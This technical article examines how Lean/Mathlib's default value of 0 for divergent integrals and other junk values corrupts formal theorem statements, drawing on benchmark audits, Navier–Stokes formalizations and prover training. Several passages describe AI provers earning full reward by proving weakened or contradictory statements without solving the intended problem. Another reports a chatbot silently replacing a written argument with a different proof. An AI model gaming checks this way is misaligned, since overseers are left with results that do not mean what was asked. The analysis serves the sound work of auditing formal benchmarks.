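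The companion's hypotheses reappear in the theorems about the integral's value. For λ ≥ 0, Berdinsky proves that the integral is positive and does not increase with λ. Both claims fail in Lean if negative λ is allowed. With ω = 1 and j = 0, the integral in Lean is 0 for every λ < 0 and jumps to √(2π), about 2.51, at λ = 0. The theorem about the derivative at λ = 0 is therefore one-sided, and its formal statement uses `HasDerivWithinAt` with the set [0, ∞). A two-sided version would be false in Lean because the function isn't continuous at 0.

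Despite the paper's title, these Lean definitions use the Bochner integral. Berdinsky justifies this on paper by noting that w is Lebesgue integrable, so its gauge integral has the same value. This argument would not extend to the oscillating integrals that motivate the gauge approach. For instance, exp(ix²) has absolute value 1 everywhere, so it is not integrable on the real line. Its improper integral is √π · exp(iπ/4), but a definition using Mathlib's Bochner integral would give 0.

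## Which mistakes have been found in practice, and what catches them?

Calculus books use the sign ∫ for two different things. A definite integral is a number, while an indefinite integral is an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is the given function. A benchmark problem named `u_math_921` mixes them up. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, use it to show AI reviewers what a wrong formal statement looks like. The original exercise asks for the indefinite integral of −1/(3 sin⁶(x/3)). The formal version puts

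```lean
∫ x, -1 / (3 * sin (x/3)^6)
```

on the left of an equation and a formula ending in `+ C` on the right. In Mathlib the left side is the integral over the whole real line, which is a single number.

The function is not integrable there. Near x = 0, sin(x/3) is close to x/3, so the function is close to −243/x⁶, and the same happens at every other multiple of 3π. The integral would diverge even without these points, because the absolute value of the function is at least ⅓ almost everywhere and the line has infinite length. The left side is therefore 0 by default.

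The correct answer to the exercise, which the substitution w = cot(x/3) gives, is

cot(x/3) + ⅔ cot³(x/3) + ⅕ cot⁵(x/3) + C.

With this formula on the right, the theorem would mean that the formula equals 0 for every C, since C is a free variable. This fails at x = 3π/2, where the cotangent is 0 and the equation becomes 0 = C. Weakening the claim to "for every x there is a C" would make it trivially true. Neither version involves an antiderivative.

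The default value did not cause this mistake. Equating an integral over the real line with an antiderivative plus C would be just as wrong for an integrable function such as e^(−x²), whose integral is √π. Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify the problem as a definition mismatch, meaning the formal statement uses the wrong mathematical concept. A correct version would state that the formula above has derivative −1/(3 sin⁶(x/3)) at every x where sin(x/3) is not 0.

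### Counting defects in benchmarks

The example comes from an audit of five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several have more than one version in circulation, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in total. They wrote 12 programs that search formal statements for hazards. One of them, for instance, reports a division a/b if it fails to prove from the hypotheses that b ≠ 0.

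The checkers produced 4,833 findings. The largest groups were:

| Hazard | Findings |
|---|---|
| division by a number that may be 0 | 1,518 |
| subtraction of natural numbers, which gives 0 instead of a negative result | 796 |
| functions such as √ and log outside their usual domain | 540 |
| division of integers, which rounds | 538 |
| an added axiom | 199 |
| a concrete counterexample to the statement | 79 |

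Most findings are warnings. For 398 of them, including 208 in ProverBench, the checkers also supply a machine-checkable proof that something is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. The totals also count a problem several times if it appears in several versions of a benchmark, so they do not give an error rate.

None of the 12 checkers looks for integrals, and the audit has no count for them. A divergent integral can trigger a warning for another reason, as the integral of 1/x on (0,1) does because of the division. A reviewer could correctly dismiss the division warning because x is positive on the interval, but the integral would still diverge. The integral of the constant 1 over the real line also diverges, and it contains nothing that the checkers detect. The audit shows that default values are a frequent hazard in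 benchmark statements, but not how often the integral's default is involved.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured how defects affect provers' scores. They corrected 20 problems with proven defects and ran two AI provers on both versions. The original statements were unprovable, so neither prover solved any. After the correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Defects can also raise scores. The provers' pass rates were lower on a version of ProofNet in which human reviewers had repaired statements that were too weak. A missing integrability hypothesis can raise or lower scores, depending on where the integral appears in the statement.

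### Bounded energy in the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity v(x, t) and pressure of a fluid at position x and time t. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for deciding whether they always have smooth solutions with bounded energy, where the energy at time t is the integral of ‖v(x, t)‖² over space. If this integral diverges, Mathlib sets it to 0, so a solution with infinite energy satisfies the formal bound.

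Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, part of a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, avoids the problem. Its definition of a solution on the whole of space contains two conditions on the energy. One is the upper bound, which has to hold for all times t ≥ 0. The other is

```lean
MemLp (fun x => ‖v x t‖) 2
```

for every t ≥ 0, shown here without namespaces and types. This makes ‖v‖² integrable, so the energy integral always has its ordinary value.

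A simple flow shows what would happen without this second condition. Suppose a fluid is at rest at time 0 and no force acts on it. One solution is v = 0. Another is

v(x, t) = (t, 0, 0), p(x, t) = −x₁,

where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. The velocity is the same everywhere, so its spatial derivatives vanish and the equations reduce to ∂v/∂t = −∇p. Both sides equal (1, 0, 0). In this solution all of space accelerates together, and the energy is infinite at every time t > 0. Mathlib's integral of ‖v‖² is 0, so the upper bound alone would admit the flow.

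The prize can be won by proving either existence or breakdown. On the whole of space, existence means that every admissible initial velocity has a solution with bounded energy. Breakdown means that for some initial velocity and some force, no such solution exists. Without `MemLp`, solutions with infinite energy would also count, which would make existence easier to prove and breakdown harder, because a proof of breakdown would have to rule them out too.

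Mathlib also gives the derivative a default value of 0 wherever a function is not differentiable. Google DeepMind's file defines the divergence of a velocity field through this derivative, and its documentation includes a warning that the divergence is 0 at such points. A field that is differentiable nowhere would therefore count as incompressible, but the definition of a solution also requires smoothness. At t = 0 an ordinary derivative would depend on values of v before the starting time, so the file uses a one-sided derivative there.

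Earlier objections to Lean versions of the problem concerned logic. Joseph (2025) presented one such version, *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, on the Lean forum. Kim Morrison pointed out that its final statement fixed the initial data first and then claimed "existence or breakdown" for those data, whereas the problem asks whether existence holds for all data or fails for some. Mario Carneiro noted that even the corrected "or" is trivial, since one of the two must be true by logic alone, so a solver has to choose which one to prove.

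*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a repository of such statements, has a history of corrections, including this one. Its maintainers removed the combined statement in June 2026, found that it had returned in July, and removed it again in September. They also closed a loophole involving an empty domain and corrected the required degree of smoothness. In that history, they do not attribute any of these errors to the default value of the integral.

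### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of breakdown, with a written paper and a Lean formalization. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two and quote parts of the Lean code. One of the quoted lemmas concerns two solutions u and v of the same problem and assumes several bounds on their size. The first of these hypotheses, slightly shortened, is

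```lean
(hM : ∀ t ∈ Icc 0 T, MemLp (fun x => (u - v) (t, x)) 2 volume ∧
    comparisonLpNorm 2 (fun x => (u - v) (t, x)) ≤ M₀)
```

The norm in the second line is a real number, so it is finite even if the true norm is infinite. The `MemLp` condition in the first line excludes that case. The lemma's other bounds also come with a `MemLp` or `Integrable` condition.

The lemma bounds the absolute value of an integral from above, and an integral with default value 0 would also satisfy the bound. But the integrand is smooth and has a factor that vanishes outside a bounded region, so it is integrable. The proof takes the bound from the lemma `actual_flux_integrable_and_le_canonicalNorm`, whose name suggests that it establishes both integrability and the bound. The quoted lemma is an intermediate step, so it does not show how the final theorem encodes bounded energy, but integrability is explicit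 in the quoted code where it matters.

Bastounis and colleagues instead argue that the Lean proof doesn't check the proof in OpenAI's paper, because the two differ. In Lemma 8.6, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution to an auxiliary equation by the first m + 4 derivatives of the given function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. The paper's proof uses a series whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses one with the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

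The second example is the conclusion of the lemma quoted above. In the paper, the bound contains only a norm of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also contains a norm of the gradient of that difference, because the Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses an inequality that involves derivatives.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that an AI system told to produce a Lean proof that compiles may replace a written argument with a different one, even when the written argument is faulty. To demonstrate this, they gave a chatbot a proof of a polynomial inequality that used a wrong factorization and asked for a Lean version. It returned a correct proof with the right factorization.

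Neither discrepancy involves default values, and a difference between intermediate lemmas doesn't change the final statement. A missing integrability hypothesis in the final statement, or in a definition it uses, would change the theorem's meaning even if the Lean proof followed the paper line by line.

### Compiled proofs as a reward

AI provers often learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded kinds of attempts more likely. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a report by ByteDance's Seed AI4Math team, describes a prover that receives a reward of 1 if Lean verifies a complete proof and −1 otherwise. The reward does not depend on how the proof works or on what the author of the statement meant.

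Suppose someone wants to state that the integral of e⁻ˣ over (0, ∞) is at most 1, but forgets the interval:

```lean
theorem exp_bound : (∫ x : ℝ, Real.exp (-x)) ≤ 1
```

The intended proof would evaluate the integral over the half-line. But the statement as written integrates e⁻ˣ over the whole line, so a prover can show that the function is not integrable there, replace the integral with 0 and conclude that 0 ≤ 1. This proof earns the full reward. Because the proof is valid, Lean would still accept it if the kernel were improved.

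However, a prover can't choose to use the default value. If a function is integrable, it can't be proved non-integrable, and its integral has the ordinary value. The default can help only if the statement covers a non-integrable function. This happens when the author has made a mistake, as here, or when the theorem is about an arbitrary function f. In the second case, a proof may treat integrable and non-integrable f separately. The non-integrable case may take one line, but the prover still has to prove the integrable case in full.

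The ByteDance team selected its training problems by difficulty. It removed statements that an earlier version of the model had proved more than three times, and statements that the model could not prove under any of its prompts. The first rule removes many statements that have become trivial, and the second removes statements that a missing hypothesis has made false. A statement that is weaker than intended but still moderately hard passes both. During training, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. An attempt counts as successful if it proves the formal statement, whether or not that statement matches its source.

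Two cases outside integration show that provers do use faulty statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that an earlier version of CombiBench contained a problem about a repeating word with smallest period N. One formal hypothesis was that no number below N, including 0, is a period. In Lean, 0 is a period of every word, so the hypotheses were contradictory. A model derived a contradiction from them and so proved the theorem without solving the actual problem. The other case is Erdős Problem 124, which Harmonic's system Aristotle solved in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

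### Checking lemmas before proving them

*Seed-Prover 1.5* applies a stricter rule to a second model, which plans long proofs. This sketch model receives a formal statement and a proof in ordinary language, breaks the proof into Lean lemmas, and derives the theorem from them without proving the lemmas. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but it accepts the plan even if one of them is false.

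For this reason, the reward for a sketch has three conditions:

- It contains at least three lemmas.
- Lean accepts its structure.
- A quality score from AI reviewers is at least 0.7.

A sketch that meets all three conditions gets 1, and any other gets −1. For the quality score, an AI model that works in ordinary language first checks each lemma. If it finds any lemma mathematically invalid, the score is −1. Otherwise another model rates the sketch as a whole on criteria that include how closely it follows the written proof, whether its lemmas are easier than the theorem, and what role Lean's junk values play.

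Analyzing junk values matters because a check in ordinary language can lead a reader to accept a false statement or reject a provable one. For example, a mathematician would normally accept the addition law stated for all f and g, but in Lean it is false without integrability hypotheses. A mathematician would also reject the lemma that the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 equals 0, which Lean can prove.

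When the finished system works on a problem, a third model tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the system sends the sketch back for revision. This can expose a missing integrability hypothesis that makes a lemma false, but not one that makes a lemma easier to prove, because that lemma is true and the prover will prove it.

A reviewer, human or AI, also needs correct information about the default values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give their AI reviewers short guides to Mathlib's conventions. One guide gives the logarithm of x as 0 for all x ≤ 0. Mathlib defines it as log |x| for negative x, so the guide is correct only for x = 0 and x = −1.

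This error would affect a review of the formula for the integral of 1/x stated without its hypothesis. Mathlib assigns the integral from −1 to 2 the value 0, so the formula fails there only because log(−2) is not 0. A reviewer who relied on the guide would take log(−2) to be 0 and find the equation correct. It is safer to look up the definition in Mathlib or have Lean prove the value.

### AutoIP's tests and reviews

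Clason and colleagues test the statements in AutoIP, their AI-written library, with a program that generates two tasks for each one. The first is to exhibit a case in which the hypotheses hold, which shows that the theorem applies to something. The second is to exhibit a case in which they fail, which shows that the hypotheses exclude something. AI agents had to prove that each of the library's 503 tasks, which they call non-vacuity obligations, can be met.

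The tests exposed a flaw in a textbook theorem about methods for solving equations Tx = y from inexact data, where T is a linear operator. The theorem assumes that a single method satisfies an error bound for every ρ > 0, where ρ limits the size of the solutions considered and the bound shrinks to 0 with ρ. Since x = 0 is admissible for every ρ and the bound becomes arbitrarily small, the method has to return exactly 0 for data close to 0. Many standard methods can do this only in degenerate cases, such as T = 0.

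At first the agents met the obligation with such a case, the zero operator on a trivial space, and nobody was concerned. Clason and colleagues later required nontrivial examples, and this theorem was then the only one for which the agents still used the zero operator. An AI review explained why, and Clason and colleagues removed the theorem from the library. The Lean proofs had never used it, although the written proofs they were based on did.

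They say such tests would not have caught the earlier lemma about dimensions, in which a junk value distorted a hypothesis. That hypothesis holds in some cases and fails in others, so it passes both tests.

The same is true of many conditions on integrals, such as the earlier bound of 1 on the energy over (0,1). The constant ½ satisfies the bound and the constant 2 does not. These examples meet both obligations, but neither shows that 1/√x also satisfies the bound. A test for integrals would have to require an example that meets the hypotheses and has a non-integrable integrand.

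Requiring nontrivial examples can catch a mistake by accident. For the earlier theorem about u″ = u with bounded energy, an agent looking for a nonzero example could find eˣ, which refutes the theorem.

Clason and colleagues also had AI agents compare each formal statement with its source. In an early round, Claude Opus 5 judged 17 of the library's 224 entries (about 8%) to be mismatches. They then reorganized the library, giving each entry its own file with a single formal statement. Three further rounds with Claude Opus 5.5 covered between 205 and 229 entries each and found one mismatch in total. Clason and colleagues credit the drop partly to the new organization, but the newer model may also have contributed. These figures cover mismatches of every kind, with no separate count of those involving junk values or integrals.

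The benchmark audit tested AI reviewers on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. People had already reported errors in most of these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its flags correct. Both models, from 2025, were much better at detecting missing or incorrect hypotheses than mistranslated logic.

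Integrability is hard to check by comparing a formal statement with its source, because the source often leaves it unstated. If the formal statement also omits the hypothesis, the two appear to agree. If it includes the hypothesis, a reviewer may object that the source does not. Clason and colleagues describe a procedure by Scott Armstrong in which every formal hypothesis must come from the source, belong to the basic setup, or be a correction approved by the author. An integrability hypothesis that the source only implies would probably need the author's approval.

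### Checking one statement

Some of these checks can be combined into a procedure for a single statement about integrals. Hardy's inequality compares a nonnegative function f on (0, ∞) with its running average, which at x is the integral of f from 0 to x, divided by x. It says that the integral of the squared average is at most 4 times the integral of f². A direct translation is:

```lean
theorem hardy (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ∀ x, 0 ≤ f x) :
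    (∫ x in Set.Ioi (0:ℝ), ((∫ t in (0:ℝ)..x, f t) / x) ^ 2)
      ≤ 4 * ∫ x in Set.Ioi (0:ℝ), f x ^ 2
```

The statement contains three integrals: the integral of the squared average on the left, the integral of f² on the right, and the inner integral of f from 0 to x, which is a separate integral for each x.

**Replace each one by 0.** This shows what the statement says if the function in question is not integrable.

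| Integral replaced by 0 | What the inequality becomes |
|---|---|
| the integral of f² | the left side is at most 0 |
| the integral of the squared average | 0 is at most 4 times the integral of f², which is always true |
| the inner integral, for some x | the average is 0 at those x, so the left side may be too small |

The first row is a warning that the theorem may be false. On paper, the inequality is trivial when the integral of f² is infinite, but in Lean the right side is then 0.

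**Ask for proofs of integrability.** For the right side, this means adding a hypothesis:

```lean
(hf2 : IntegrableOn (fun x => f x ^ 2) (Set.Ioi 0))
```

It also ensures that the function inside the inner integral is integrable. Since f is never negative, it is the square root of f² and therefore measurable. Since f ≤ 1 + f², it is integrable on every bounded interval.

The left side needs a companion theorem stating that the squared average is integrable. Hardy's inequality includes the claim that this integral is finite, but the formal inequality does not, because it would also hold if the integral diverged.

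**One check is to try to prove the negation.** For the original statement, this requires a function f for which f² is not integrable but the square of its average is. The function 1/√x on (0,1), extended by 0, may come to mind first, but it is not a counterexample. Its square is 1/x on (0,1), which is not integrable, so the right side is 0. Its average on (0,1) is 2/√x, whose square 4/x is not integrable either, so the left side is also 0 and the inequality holds.

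Moving the singularity away from 0 gives a counterexample. Let f(x) = 1/√(x − 1) for x between 1 and 2, and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. The right side is still 0. The integral of f from 0 to x is now 0 up to x = 1, then 2√(x − 1) up to x = 2, and 2 from there on. The squared average is at most 4/x² for x ≥ 1 and 0 before that, so it is integrable. Its integral is

(4 log 2 − 2) + 2 = 4 log 2,

where the first term comes from the interval from 1 to 2 and the second from everything beyond 2. The theorem would therefore imply that 4 log 2, or about 2.77, is at most 0.

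The counterexample checker in the benchmark audit would not find this function because it tries only small finite sets of values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. A person or an AI prover has to construct it. With `hf2` added, the counterexample no longer applies and the theorem is true. A version with 5 instead of 4 would also be true and pass every step of this procedure, so someone still has to compare the constant with the source.
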